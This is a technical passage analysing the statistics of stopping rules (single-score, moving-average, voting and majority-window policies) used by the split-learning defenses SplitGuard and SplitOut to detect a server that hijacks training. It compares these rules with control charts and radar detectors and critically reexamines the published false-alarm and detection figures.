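Let each score have variance $v$, and let $\rho_j$ be the correlation between two scores that are $j$ places apart. The variance of a sum is the total of the covariances between all pairs of its terms. Each of the $k$ scores contributes $v$ once for itself, and there are $k-j$ pairs at distance $j$, each of which counts twice. Dividing by $k^2$ gives the variance of the mean:

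$$\operatorname{Var}(\text{mean}) = \frac{v}{k}\left[1+2\sum_{j=1}^{k-1}\left(1-\frac{j}{k}\right)\rho_j\right].$$

If the scores are independent, every $\rho_j$ is zero and the variance falls to $v/k$. Suppose instead that $\rho_j=0.9^j$, so neighboring scores have a correlation of 0.9 and scores two places apart have a correlation of 0.81. For $k=10$, the bracket is then 7.28 and the variance of the mean is $0.73v$. Averaging these ten scores reduces the noise only as much as averaging $10/7.28$, or about 1.4, independent scores, a number called the effective sample size.

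| Window $k$ | Average arrival of the $k$-th score ($N=20$, $P_F=0.1$) | Variance if independent | Variance if $\rho_j=0.9^j$ | Effective sample size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Batch 30 | 100% | 100% | 1 |
| 10 | Batch 120 | 10% | 73% | 1.4 |
| 20 | Batch 220 | 5% | 55% | 1.8 |
| 50 | Batch 520 | 2% | 31% | 3.2 |

The effect on false alarms is even larger than it appears from the table, because the tail of a normal distribution shrinks so quickly. Suppose honest scores are normally distributed and the threshold is 1.5 standard deviations below their mean. A single score then falls below the threshold 6.7% of the time. The mean of ten scores falls below it about once in a million times if the scores are independent, but 3.9% of the time with the correlations above. The client has then waited 90 batches for a fairly small improvement.

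The value 0.9 is only an illustration, but there is another reason to doubt that averaging SplitGuard scores helps, whatever the value. The gradient sets only grow, so the latest score already uses all the gradients that went into the earlier ones.

When measurements are independent and have equal variance, the mean of several running averages never has a lower variance than the latest running average alone. If each measurement has variance 1, the running average after ten measurements has a variance of 0.10. If the client instead takes the mean of all ten running averages, the variance is 0.17, because the first measurement is part of every running average and gets 29% of the weight, while the tenth is part of only one and gets 1%. The difference nearly disappears later in the run. The mean of the 41st to 50th running averages has a variance of 0.0213, against 0.0200 for the 50th alone.

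SplitGuard's score isn't a plain average, so this argument doesn't prove that *Avg-k* is useless there. One could test this by comparing *Avg-10* with a version of *Fast* that first checks at batch 120. The published tables give only one *Fast* result per dataset, usually with a much earlier alarm, so they can't be used to separate the effect of averaging from the effect of waiting.

Averaging can help more when each score uses mostly new data, as with Gradients Scrutinizer's set gap. An unusual batch can then distort one score without affecting the next, and a mean over ten batches would reduce its effect.

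### Old scores in the window

A moving average can also raise a false alarm that a single score would not. Scores can't go above 1, so later high scores in an honest run can do very little to offset a bad start. A score's shortfall is the distance between it and 1. The mean of $k$ scores is below $T$ exactly when their total shortfall exceeds $k(1-T)$. At a threshold of 0.9, *Avg-10* raises an alarm when the total shortfall exceeds 1.0, and *Avg-20* when it exceeds 2.0.

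Here are ten invented scores from an honest run that begins badly:

| Score number | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6–10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score | 0.30 | 0.45 | 0.80 | 0.93 | 0.96 | 0.98 each |

The first two scores have a combined shortfall of 1.25, which is already too much. When the tenth score arrives, the mean is 0.834 and *Avg-10* reports an attack, although the last seven scores were all above 0.9. A *Fast* client that started checking at the fourth score would have continued. One more score of 0.98, about ten batches later, would have pushed the 0.30 out of the window and raised the mean to 0.902, but the client had already stopped an honest run. If the scores had stayed at 0.98, *Avg-20* would also have continued, with a mean of 0.907 after 20 scores.

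This could explain why *Avg-10* stopped more honest CIFAR-10 runs than *Fast*. It also makes the warm-up index matter more for *Avg-k* than one might expect. Starting the scores a little later would help, as would discarding the first few scores before filling the window.

The squashing function makes the problem worse. It compresses high values of $S$ into a narrow band below 1 but leaves low values spread out, so one very low score outweighs many good ones. A client could instead average the raw values first and then apply the sigmoid. In the example, with $\alpha=7$ and $\beta=1$, this gives 0.93 instead of 0.834 and avoids the false alarm. But during an attack, a few very high raw values could then hide some low ones.

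Old scores cause the opposite error when a server starts out honest and attacks later. The window is full of good scores, and the client has to collect enough bad ones to outweigh them. If honest scores have the value $h$ and attacked scores drop at once to $a$, the number of attacked scores $m$ needed for an alarm is the smallest whole number that satisfies

$$m > k\,\frac{h-T}{h-a}.$$

With $h=0.98$ and $a=0.60$, *Avg-10* needs three attacked scores to detect the attack, or about 30 batches at $P_F=0.1$. *Avg-50* needs eleven attacked scores. For a milder attack with $a=0.85$, *Avg-10* needs seven. *Fast* would report either attack at the first attacked score.

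The assumption that scores drop immediately is too generous for SplitGuard, because the old honest gradients keep its scores high for a while after a late attack begins. *Fast* removes the delay caused by the window, but not the delay caused by the old gradients.

### The same rules as control charts

Factories have used rules of this kind for a century. In 1924, Walter Shewhart of Bell Labs proposed the control chart, on which an engineer plots a measurement of the product over time and draws limits three standard deviations above and below its normal average. When a point falls outside the limits, the engineer looks for a cause. *Fast* is a Shewhart chart with only a lower limit.

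If the measurements are independent and normally distributed, a point falls outside the two limits by chance 0.27% of the time, so the average run length is 370 points. With a lower limit only, it is about 740. Over the 92 or so scores of an MNIST epoch, that lower limit would still stop 12% of honest runs. Reducing this to 1% would require a limit about 3.7 standard deviations below the average. A factory can tolerate an occasional false alarm because the engineer investigates and restarts the machine. False alarms do much more harm when a split-learning client ends the collaboration at the first alarm, because each one ends an honest run.

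Even these figures are probably too optimistic for SplitGuard. Honest scores cluster just below 1 with a long tail on the low side, so very low values are likely to be more common than a bell curve predicts. Shewhart justified his limits by their record in practice and did not rely on the bell curve.

A Shewhart chart detects large changes quickly and small ones slowly. If the lower limit is three standard deviations below the mean, a drop of three standard deviations gives each score a 50% chance of crossing it, so detection takes two scores on average. A drop of one standard deviation gives each score only a 2.3% chance, so detection takes 44 scores on average, or 440 batches at $P_F=0.1$. Plain FSHA usually produces a large drop in the SplitGuard score, so a single score is often enough. An attacker who mixes in some honest training produces a smaller drop, and averaging could help in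 that case.

*Avg-k* corresponds to the moving-average chart, except that Erdoğan and colleagues kept the threshold at 0.9 for every $k$. Quality engineers narrow the limits as the window grows, since the mean of $k$ independent points varies less than a single point. For $k=10$, the limit moves from 3 standard deviations below the average to $3/\sqrt{10}$, or 0.95. The chart then has a 56% chance of detecting a drop of one standard deviation once attacked scores fill the window. Because the threshold in *Avg-k* is fixed, longer windows can reduce false alarms but don't become more sensitive to small drops.

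Narrowing the limit can cause many false alarms if the scores are correlated. With $\rho_j=0.9^j$, the standard deviation of a ten-score mean is 0.85 of a single score's, compared with 0.32 for independent scores. A limit at 0.95 single-score standard deviations is then only 1.1 standard deviations of the mean away, and gives a false alarm at 13% of checks instead of 0.13%. A client that wants to use the narrower limit should measure the spread of the averages in honest runs rather than calculate it from the spread of single scores.

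### Exponentially weighted averages

A moving average gives the last $k$ scores equal weight and ignores everything older. The exponentially weighted moving average (EWMA), which S. W. Roberts proposed for control charts, lets the weight fade gradually. The client keeps one number, $z$, and updates it with each new score $x_i$:

$$z_i=\lambda x_i+(1-\lambda)z_{i-1}.$$

The weight $\lambda$ is between 0 and 1. The score from $j$ steps ago has weight $\lambda(1-\lambda)^j$ in the current average. At $\lambda=1$ only the latest score counts, and the rule is *Fast*. A smaller $\lambda$ gives older scores more weight, which reduces noise but slows the response. For quality control, one textbook recommends values from 0.05 to 0.25.

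For independent scores, the variance of the EWMA $z$ approaches $v\lambda/(2-\lambda)$. Setting $\lambda=2/(k+1)$ makes this equal to $v/k$, the variance of an average of $k$ scores, so the EWMA that matches *Avg-10* has $\lambda\approx0.18$. Correlation between scores makes both methods less effective at reducing variance, by about the same amount. With $\rho_j=0.9^j$, the variance falls only to $0.66v$ for this EWMA and $0.73v$ for *Avg-10*.

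In practice, an EWMA differs from a windowed average at the start of training, because it needs a starting value $z_0$ rather than a full window. The client can set $z_0$ to the score it expects from an honest server. Suppose $z_0$ is 0.98, the threshold is 0.9, and a hijacking server produces scores of 0.60 from the beginning. With $\lambda=0.2$, the average falls to 0.904 and then 0.843, so the client stops after two scores, around batch 40. With $\lambda=0.05$, it stops after five, around batch 70. With *Avg-10*, it wouldn't stop until batch 120.

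In the honest run with the bad start, the first score of 0.30 lowers the average to 0.844 at $\lambda=0.2$, which immediately triggers a false alarm. At $\lambda=0.05$ the average never goes below 0.915, and the client continues. In this invented case, the slow EWMA avoids the false alarm that *Avg-10* raises and catches the early attack sooner. It is slower than *Avg-10* against a late attack with the same scores, needing five attacked scores instead of three.

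The good result at the start depends heavily on $z_0$, because at $\lambda=0.05$ the starting value still has 60% of the weight after ten scores. If a client sets $z_0$ to 0.98 when honest scores on its task are usually closer to 0.92, it will take longer than necessary to detect a problem.

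## Group votes and majority windows

A moving average lets one very low score outweigh many good ones. SplitGuard's third policy, *Voting*, avoids this by counting low groups of scores instead of averaging everything. In the first preprint, Erdoğan and colleagues used ten groups of five:

```
def voting(S, c=10, n=5, T=0.9):
    votes = 0
    for i in range(c):
        group = S[i*n : (i+1)*n]
        if mean(group) < T:
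            votes += 1
    return votes > c/2
```

Here `c` is the number of groups and `n` is the group size. Each group with a mean below 0.9 adds one vote for an attack. The client stops training if there are at least six votes, so a 5–5 tie counts as honest.

At $P_F=0.1$, fifty scores take about 500 batches to arrive after the warm-up. The decision therefore comes at about batch 520 on MNIST and batch 550 on CIFAR-10, which match the average alarm times in the preprint. The function slices from the start of the list, so it always uses the first fifty scores. The client makes one decision per run, and an attack that starts later can't change it.

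### Stopping before the last group

The client often doesn't need all fifty scores. Once six groups are low, the other four can't change the outcome, so the client can report the attack after as few as 30 scores. On MNIST, stopping early moves the earliest alarm from about batch 520 to about batch 320. It doesn't change the decision in any run, so the true and false positive rates stay the same. The client can also rule out an alarm once five groups have reached 0.9, which takes at least 25 scores.

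If each group is low with probability $g$, independently of the others, the sixth low group is group number $m$ with probability

$$\binom{m-1}{5}g^6(1-g)^{m-6}.$$

At $g=0.9$, runs that end in an alarm take an average of 6.7 groups, or about 33 scores. Miller's *An Alternative Method for Analyzing the Double Threshold Detector* (1985) analyzes radar detectors this way. One advantage is that the formula doesn't include the total number of groups.

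The client can stop slightly earlier still because scores can't go above 1. A group of five has a mean below 0.9 when its total shortfall from 1 exceeds 0.5, and later scores can't reduce that total. If a hijacking server produces scores of 0.60, two scores are enough to make a group low, so the client can count the sixth group after 27 scores.

The same shortcut works for a moving average. The mean of the first fifty scores must end up below 0.9 once they fall short of 1 by a total of more than 5, which takes 13 scores of 0.60. A client using *Avg-50* could therefore stop around batch 150 on MNIST without changing any decision, whereas the average alarm in the preprint came at batch 530. The preprint's alarm times show that Erdoğan and colleagues used neither shortcut.

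### Counting versus averaging

In this example the average settles sooner than the vote because it takes account of how low each score is. For the same reason, a short bad patch affects it more. Suppose an honest server produces nine groups with a mean of 0.97 and one group with a mean of 0.20. The overall mean is

$$\frac{9\times0.97+0.20}{10}=0.893,$$

so an average of all fifty scores raises a false alarm. The vote is 1 to 9 and the client continues. It would continue even if the bad group had a mean of zero.

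*Voting* can also stop the client when *Avg-50* raises no alarm. If six groups have a mean of 0.89 and four have a mean of 0.99, the overall mean is 0.93, but the vote is 6 to 4 to stop. *Voting* ignores a few deep drops but reacts to many shallow ones, so it isn't simply more lenient than *Avg-50*.

Voting works better with consecutive groups because honest runs tend to have their worst scores at the start. Suppose the first six scores are 0.20 and the other 44 are 0.97. Consecutive grouping produces two low groups. If the client assigned scores to groups in rotation, each of the six bad scores would land in a different group and pull its mean down to 0.82. The client would then count six low groups and stop an honest run.

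*Voting* stopped 2% of honest CIFAR-10 runs, compared with 13% for *Avg-50*, although both need fifty scores. *Voting* could have stopped fewer because it resists bad patches or because it involves fewer decisions. It makes one decision, while a client that checks *Avg-50* after every score makes about 24 in a CIFAR-10 epoch. A fair comparison would apply both rules once, to the same fifty scores.

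### The median-of-means guarantee

More than half of the group means are below 0.9 exactly when their median is below 0.9. With ten groups, the median here means the higher of the two middle values. Voting is therefore a test on the median of means, an estimator statisticians use for data with extreme values.

Lugosi and Mendelson (2019), in *Mean estimation and regression under heavy-tailed distributions*, give the standard guarantee. Suppose the data are independent draws from one distribution with mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2$. With $k$ groups of $m$ values each, the median of means $\hat\mu$ satisfies

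$$P\left(|\hat\mu-\mu|>\frac{2\sigma}{\sqrt m}\right)\le e^{-k/8}.$$

The proof takes two steps:

1. Chebyshev's inequality limits how often a quantity can be far from its mean, whatever the shape of its distribution. It implies that each group mean misses $\mu$ by more than $2\sigma/\sqrt m$ with probability at most 1/4.
2. The median can miss by that much only if at least half of the group means do. Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how far a sum of independent bounded quantities can stray, shows that this has probability at most $e^{-k/8}$.

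The argument holds even if scores don't follow a bell curve, which is useful because honest SplitGuard scores have a long tail on the low side. But the guarantee is weak for ten groups, since $e^{-10/8}$ is 29%. Calculating the binomial probability directly shows that the chance of six or more low groups is at most 2.0% if the honest mean is at least $2\sigma/\sqrt5$, or $0.89\sigma$, above the threshold. For a plain average of all fifty scores, Chebyshev's inequality gives a bound of 2.5%, so the vote has almost no advantage here.

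The advantage grows with the number of groups, because $e^{-k/8}$ eventually falls much faster than Chebyshev's bound for the plain average, which is $1/(4k)$ at the same distance. The two bounds cross at about 41 groups. With five scores per group, collecting 41 groups would take more than two MNIST epochs.

Using a median also loses precision when the data contain no outliers. Lugosi and Mendelson cite a result by Minsker and Strawn that, for data with a finite third moment, the variance of the median of means approaches $\pi/2$ times that of the plain mean if the number of groups grows slowly enough with the sample size. A client would then need about 57% more scores for the same precision.

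SplitGuard scores have a finite variance because they lie between 0 and 1, but they aren't independent, and their distribution changes as the model improves. *Sub-Gaussian mean estimators* (2015) contains a slightly more general version, in which the group means need only be independent, with equal means and bounded variances. SplitGuard's group means don't satisfy those conditions either. If the correlation between scores $j$ places apart is $0.9^j$, as in the earlier example, the means of neighboring groups of five have a correlation of 0.71, and averaging five scores removes only 15% of the variance.

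*Robust Nonparametric Methods for α-Mixing Sequences via Median-of-Means* (Lovas and Tukora, 2026) replaces independence with a weaker condition, that the dependence between past and future values fades to zero as the gap between them grows. It also requires every value to have the same distribution. Like *Voting*, it uses consecutive groups from a single sequence. With adjusted constants, its bounds still hold if an adversary corrupts a small share of the groups. This is encouraging for a client whose honest runs begin with a few bad groups.

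However, SplitGuard's scores probably don't meet the fading condition. In the simplified case where each score is a running average, the correlation between score $n$ and score $n+10$ is $\sqrt{n/(n+10)}$, which approaches 1 as training goes on. The main bound also requires more than 14 groups, so it doesn't cover the ten groups in *Voting*. Gradients Scrutinizer's set gap is a more natural candidate because the client computes it from the current batch alone.

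### SplitOut's majority window

SplitOut also uses majority rule, but it counts verdicts on single gradients. The client records a 1 for each "outlier" and a 0 for each "inlier" in a list `V`, and looks at the last $w$ entries:

```
def window_majority(V, w=10):
    return len(V) >= w and sum(V[-w:]) > w/2
```

Erdoğan and colleagues used $w=10$ for their main results. The first decision comes at batch 10, and an alarm requires six outliers. After that, each new verdict replaces the oldest one and the client decides again, for a total of 929 decisions in an MNIST epoch. The client can stop early here too, for example when the first six verdicts are all "outlier" and an alarm at batch 10 is therefore certain.

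If each verdict is "outlier" with probability $p$, independently of the others, the probability of a majority among $n$ verdicts is

$$\sum_{k=\lfloor n/2\rfloor+1}^{n}\binom nk p^k(1-p)^{n-k}.$$

*Generalizing Condorcet's Jury Theorem to Social Networks* (2025) gives the formula in this form, which works for even $n$ as well as odd. For a window of ten, the results are:

| Probability that one verdict is "outlier" | Probability of at least six outliers in ten |
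|---|---|
| 5% | 0.0003% |
| 10% | 0.015% |
| 30% | 4.7% |
| 50% | 38% |
| 60% | 63% |
| 70% | 85% |
| 90% | 99.8% |

The Marquis de Condorcet's jury theorem, published in 1785, describes how the reliability of a majority vote depends on the number of voters. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) explains, the theorem assumes that voters are independent and that each is right with the same probability, above one half. The majority of an odd number of voters then becomes more reliable as the number grows, and approaches certainty. If each voter is right less than half the time, adding voters makes the majority less reliable. With SplitOut's window of ten, a vote catches an attack more often than a single score does only if each score is right more than about 58% of the time, instead of 50%, because a tie counts as honest.

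The table describes one window, but a client checks many windows in a run. Under the same assumptions, the probability that the number of outliers rises from five to six at a given batch is $126\,p^6(1-p)^5$. At $p=10\%$, this gives a false positive rate of at most 7% over an MNIST epoch, whereas a client that stopped at the first outlier would almost certainly leave an honest server. But if an attack produces outliers in only 30% of batches, the count rises to six only about once every 65 batches, while the first outlier arrives after about three batches on average.

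Verdicts were weak when Erdoğan and colleagues started attacks in the second epoch. With a reference collection made from a quarter of the second-epoch data, triggering on one outlier verdict caught 92% of attacks, but requiring a majority of ten verdicts caught only 44%.

The margin of a vote contains information that neither policy uses. *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers* (2026) gives the probability that a majority is right when it wins by $d$ votes and each voter is independently right with probability $p$:

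$$\frac{1}{1+\left(\frac{1-p}{p}\right)^d}.$$

At $p=0.7$, a 6–4 majority is right 84% of the time and a 10–0 majority 99.98% of the time. These figures apply to an alarm only if the client considers an attack and an honest server equally likely beforehand. If attacks are rare, the probability that a 6–4 alarm is right is well below 84%.

### Verdicts with a shared cause

SplitOut's results show that its verdicts aren't independent and that its errors cluster. On CIFAR-10, 98% of honest runs had at least one outlier. If verdicts were independent, that would imply that each was wrong about 0.5% of the time, and fewer than one honest run in a hundred million would have six errors in a window of ten and end in a false alarm. The measured share of honest runs that ended in a false alarm was 2%.

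Voters can make the same mistakes without influencing each other. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, common causes, such as shared evidence, are enough to correlate their votes. In SplitOut, the shared evidence is the reference collection.

Suppose that in 90% of honest SplitOut runs the reference collection is good and 2% of verdicts are "outlier", while in the other 10% the collection is poor and 60% of verdicts are "outlier". Overall, 7.8% of verdicts are wrong. If verdicts were independent, about 0.004% of ten-verdict windows would have a wrong majority. But in runs with a poor collection, 63% of windows have a wrong majority, which makes the overall rate 6.3%. Increasing the window to 100 verdicts would raise that rate to 9.7%. A longer window makes the client more certain of whatever its reference collection implies, so only a better collection would fix the problem.

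*A Law of Large Numbers for Weighted Majority* notes that when all voters always vote alike, the majority is right exactly as often as one voter, however many there are. Real verdicts fall somewhere between this and independence. *Majority Correctness in Social Networks* (2026) describes work by Kaniovski showing that votes with the same pairwise correlations can produce very different majority accuracies. So measuring those correlations isn't enough to estimate the rule's false positive rate, and a client would need to run the complete rule on many simulated honest runs.

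### Runs rules and radar detectors

Quality engineers also use runs rules, which require several points to agree. SQC Online's *About Control Charts* explains that these rules make up for the Shewhart chart's weakness at detecting small shifts. The best-known set comes from the Western Electric Company. SQC Online's *Western Electric Company (WECO) Rules* lists the usual three-standard-deviation limit, along with rules for two of the last three points, four of the last five, and eight in a row.

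The following probabilities are for the lower side of a chart with independent, normally distributed points. The last column assumes that the mean has dropped by one standard deviation.

| Rule | False alarm at one check | Detection at one check |
|---|---|---|
| One point at least 3 standard deviations below the center | 0.13% | 2.3% |
| Two of three at least 2 below | 0.15% | 6.8% |
| Four of five at least 1 below | 0.28% | 19% |
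| Eight in a row below the center | 0.39% | 25% |

The rules that require more agreement detect small shifts better because they use limits closer to the center. *Voting* requires six groups to agree but keeps the threshold at 0.9, so it lacks this benefit.

Engineers add these rules to the single-point limit instead of replacing it, so they can still catch a large shift immediately. A split-learning client could do the same by combining a vote with a very low single-score threshold. The extra rules cause more false alarms. According to the reference article *Western Electric rules*, using all four shortens the average run length from 370 points to 91.75.

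Radar engineers call this kind of rule binary integration or double-threshold detection. The receiver compares each returning pulse with a threshold and reports a target if at least $M$ of $N$ pulses exceed it. The textbook chapter *The Binary Detector* describes the performance as slightly poorer than that of an ideal integrator, but the method needs only simple digital circuits. A split-learning client can easily average fifty numbers, so its only reason to count votes instead would be protection against extreme scores.

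Golestani and Mallean (2008), in *Optimized Bernoulli Trial Technique for M Out of N Binary Integration*, point out that the binomial formula applies only if every look has the same probability of success. The probabilities differ in their radar because changing the pulse frequency changes the background clutter, and in honest split learning because the model improves. Suppose the first two groups in *Voting* each have a 40% chance of being low and the other eight each have a 2% chance, all independently. With the average chance of 9.6%, the binomial formula gives about 117 false alarms per million runs. The correct figure is about two, because even if both early groups are low, an alarm still requires at least four of the later groups to be low.

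### Votes across participants

Some split-learning defenses take a majority across participants or training examples instead of across time. *SecureSplit* (Dou, Cui and colleagues, 2026) protects an honest server from malicious clients that try to plant backdoors. In each round, the server transforms the embeddings (the outputs of the clients' layers) to make poisoned ones stand out. It then finds the smallest sphere, centered on the coordinate-wise median, that contains at least half of the embeddings. It enlarges this sphere by an amount that depends on the embeddings' spread and discards any embeddings still outside.

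This works only if most of the embeddings are benign. A client that uses *Voting* or a majority window can't make the same assumption about gradients, because they all come from one server. If that server hijacks training from the first batch, every gradient is malicious, and a filter that keeps gradients that agree with the majority would keep malicious ones.

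## Measured false alarms and detection times

The first SplitGuard preprint has the fullest comparison of *Fast*, *Avg-k* and *Voting*. On each of three datasets, Erdoğan and colleagues trained a ResNet, a common image-recognition network, 100 times with an FSHA server and 100 times with an honest one. Each run lasted one epoch, with $P_F=0.1$ and every label in the fake batches randomized.

Every policy detected every attack, so the policies differ only in how many honest runs they stopped and how late they stopped the hijacked ones. With 100 attacks per dataset, however, a true miss rate of up to about 3% could have gone unnoticed. "FP" is the false positive rate, and "Alarm" is the average batch at which the client detected FSHA.

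| Policy | MNIST FP | MNIST alarm | Fashion-MNIST FP | Fashion-MNIST alarm | CIFAR-10 FP | CIFAR-10 alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Fast* | 1% | 15 | 9% | 15 | 20% | 88 |
| *Avg-10* | 0% | 130 | 3% | 130 | 29% | 160 |
| *Avg-20* | 0% | 230 | 1% | 230 | 21% | 260 |
| *Avg-50* | 0% | 530 | 0% | 530 | 13% | 560 |
| *Voting* | 0% | 520 | 0% | 520 | 2% | 550 |

The best choice depends on the dataset. On MNIST, *Avg-10* stopped no honest runs, so the longer windows and *Voting* only added delay. On Fashion-MNIST, each slower policy, up to *Voting*, prevented a few more false alarms.

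On CIFAR-10, only *Fast* and *Voting* are worth considering. *Avg-10* and *Avg-20* were slower than *Fast* and stopped more honest runs, and *Avg-50* was worse than *Voting* on both measures. *Voting* would stop 18 fewer honest runs in 100 than *Fast*, but it would give a hijacking server another 462 batches before the alarm, which would come 70% of the way through the epoch.

The published version of SplitGuard added results on CIFAR-100, where *Fast* stopped 90% of honest runs and *Voting* stopped 11%. If *Fast* checked only once per run, 90% of honest runs had a low score at that check, and the score was close to useless. If it checked all of the roughly 68 scores in the epoch, a 3.3% chance of a low score at each check would produce the same 90%, assuming the checks were independent.

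False alarms became more common as the tasks got harder and the model's accuracy after one epoch fell. Erdoğan and colleagues conclude that clients should allow more time on complex tasks. They also point out that none of these policies accounts for scores that are low only because the model hasn't learned enough yet, and they expect that accounting for them would reduce false alarms.

### Problems with the published figures

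For both MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, the *Fast* alarm is reported at batch 15, which is impossible because that batch is inside the warm-up. Batch 15 would be possible if the count started after the warm-up, but the *Avg-10* alarm at batch 130 only makes sense if the count includes the warm-up. The true *Fast* alarm probably came with the first score, around batch 30, or a little later, which would still be about 100 batches before *Avg-10*.

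A discrepancy in the constants matters more. The preprint and the published version report the same false positive rates for the three original datasets, despite their different values of $\alpha$ and $\beta$. With the preprint's $\alpha=5$ and $\beta=2$, a score of 0.9 requires

$$S=\frac{1}{5}\ln\frac{\sqrt{0.9}}{1-\sqrt{0.9}}\approx 0.58 \text{ radians},$$

or about 33 degrees, compared with 18 for the published constants. A raw value of 25 degrees would therefore count as suspicious under the preprint's constants and as honest under the published ones. The rates could be identical only if these in-between values never changed the number of runs stopped, for any policy on any dataset.

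More likely, the researchers changed the constants and kept the old table. The plotted scores did change. Under FSHA they stayed below 0.6 in the preprint and below 0.8 in the published version, which is roughly the change the new constants would produce with the same raw values. If the table is the old one, its rates were measured with $\alpha=5$ and $\beta=2$, and a client using the published constants should expect fewer false alarms but a smaller margin for catching attacks. The CIFAR-100 rates appear only in the published version, so they may not be comparable with the others.

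### Whether *Avg-10* is really worse than *Fast*

*Avg-10* stopped more honest CIFAR-10 runs than *Fast*, which is odd but could be luck. The researchers don't report whether they applied both policies to the same runs, so we can't tell whether 100 runs are enough to establish the difference.

Suppose each policy had its own 100 runs and both had a true false positive rate of 24.5%, the average of the two results. The standard error of the difference would be

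$$\sqrt{\frac{2\times0.245\times0.755}{100}}\approx 6.1 \text{ percentage points}.$$

The observed nine-point gap is about 1.5 standard errors. A gap at least that large in either direction would arise by chance about 15% of the time. Reliably telling a 20% rate from a 29% rate would take about 350 runs per policy.

If both policies judged the same 100 runs, only the runs on which they disagreed help show whether one stops more runs than the other. If *Avg-10* stopped all 20 of the runs that *Fast* stopped, plus nine more, all nine disagreements went the same way, which would happen by chance one time in 256. If no run set off both policies, the disagreements split 29 to 20, which could easily be chance. The difference is significant at the usual 5% level only if *Fast* stopped no more than four runs that *Avg-10* did not.

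The data don't show that *Avg-10* is worse than *Fast*, but they give a client no reason to prefer it on CIFAR-10, where it took 72 batches longer than *Fast* to detect the attack. The fall from 29% with *Avg-10* to 13% with *Avg-50* is better established, because a difference that large would arise by chance between separate sets of runs less than 1% of the time.

### Why *Voting* stopped fewer runs than *Avg-50*

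The gap between *Avg-50* and *Voting* on CIFAR-10 is also unlikely to be due to chance. If the two policies were equally good, a gap as large as 13 runs to two would occur less than 1% of the time, whether or not they were tested on the same runs.

One possible reason is that *Avg-50* makes about 24 decisions in a CIFAR-10 epoch and *Voting* makes only one. The 24 decisions are far from independent, because neighboring windows share 49 of their 50 scores and even the first and last windows share 27. If each decision had a 2% chance of a false alarm, seven independent decisions would be enough to reach a total of 13%. For 24 overlapping windows, a rough calculation gives about 7%, assuming independent, normally distributed scores with no trend.

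The real effect is probably smaller, because correlation between scores makes the moving average change more smoothly, leaving fewer separate chances to cross the threshold. Honest scores also tend to rise as the model learns, so each new window usually replaces a low early score with a higher one, and a run that passes the first check tends to pass later ones.

The other possible reason is that *Voting* tolerates a bad start better. When fake and regular gradients look alike, $S$ is near zero, and the preprint's constants turn that into a score of 0.25. Imagine an honest run that begins with several scores of 0.25 and then jumps to 0.98 for good. The number of bad scores needed for a false alarm depends on the policy:

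| Policy | Bad opening scores needed for a false alarm | Honest CIFAR-10 runs stopped |
|---|---|---|
| *Avg-10* | 2 | 29% |
| *Avg-20* | 3 | 21% |
| *Fast*, if it first checks at the fourth score | 4 | 20% |
| *Avg-50* | 6 | 13% |
| *Voting* | 26 | 2% |

With six bad scores, the mean of all fifty is 0.892, so *Avg-50* reports an attack, but only two of the ten groups are low, so *Voting* lets the run continue. *Voting* needs six low groups to stop the run, so the bad start would have to last for 26 scores, or about 260 batches.

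The more bad scores a policy needs to raise an alarm, the lower its measured false-alarm rate. Slow starts alone could explain all five results, including the odd position of *Avg-10*, if 29% of honest runs began with at least two bad scores, 13% with at least six, and 2% with at least 26. The *Fast* row assumes a first check at the fourth score, which should arrive around batch 90, close to the average alarm at batch 88.

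This reconstruction uses five numbers, and real scores surely rise more gradually, so it doesn't prove that slow starts caused the false alarms. But it makes a policy's tolerance of low scores a better explanation than the number of decisions it makes. The researchers' code is public, so someone could settle the question by recording the scores from 100 honest runs and applying every policy to them. If slow starts are the cause, starting *Avg-50* about six scores later should remove most of its false alarms.

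### SplitOut with one verdict and with ten

SplitOut's experiments isolate the effect of a vote better, because Erdoğan and colleagues tested the same detector with windows of one and ten. With a window of one, the client stops at the first "outlier" verdict. The researchers also varied the share of the client's data used to build the reference collection of honest gradients, and ran 100 honest epochs and 100 epochs of each attack for each setting.

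The table shows results for FSHA from the first batch. Each cell gives the false positive rate, then the average alarm time in batches, converted from a share of the epoch.

| Data used for reference | CIFAR-10, one verdict | CIFAR-10, majority of ten | CIFAR-100, one verdict | CIFAR-100, majority of ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 98%, batch 1.5 | 2%, batch 10.0 | 98%, batch 1.7 | 14%, batch 10.1 |
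| 10% | 96%, batch 1.5 | 3%, batch 10.0 | 98%, batch 1.5 | 41%, batch 10.1 |
| 25% | 52%, batch 3.4 | 0%, batch 10.3 | 97%, batch 2.1 | 14%, batch 10.1 |
| 50% | 3%, batch 6.1 | 0%, batch 11.3 | 43%, batch 5.6 | 0%, batch 11.3 |
| 75% | 0%, batch 7.3 | 0%, batch 12.6 | 4%, batch 8.4 | 0%, batch 14.9 |
| 100% | 0%, batch 14.5 | 0%, batch 14.5 | 0%, batch 22.1 | 0%, batch 63.2 |

SplitOut missed only one of these attacks, on CIFAR-10 with all the data and a window of ten. With 1% of the data, the vote cut the CIFAR-10 false positive rate from 98% to 2% and delayed the alarm by fewer than nine batches. SplitGuard's *Voting* also stopped 2% of honest CIFAR-10 runs, but its average alarm came at batch 550. SplitOut had the same false positive rate and raised the alarm at batch 10, mostly because it produces a decision for every batch, but it requires the client to know the server's architecture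 and run the simulation beforehand.

On MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, SplitOut stopped no honest runs at any setting. Acting on a single verdict detected the attack by about the second batch, so waiting for ten verdicts only delayed the alarm.

SplitOut did about as well against the backdoor attack and SplitSpy, an attack designed to evade SplitGuard, both of which also start with the first batch. With 1% of the data and a window of ten, it detected every run of both attacks on all four datasets, with average detection times between batches 10 and 13.

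The CIFAR-100 false positive rates are less certain. For a window of ten and 1% of the data, Erdoğan and colleagues give 2% in their main results but 14% in their detailed results, a gap too large to be chance. The 41% rate with 10% of the data is also strange, since more reference data should help. It may be a typing error, because 41 is 14 with the digits reversed.

On the project page, Erdoğan and colleagues describe the false positive rate on both CIFAR datasets as small and falling to zero with more data, and they say that local training on 1–10% of the data is typically required. In the detailed results, the rate reached zero only with 25% of the data on CIFAR-10 and 50% on CIFAR-100.

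### What a 98% false positive rate hides

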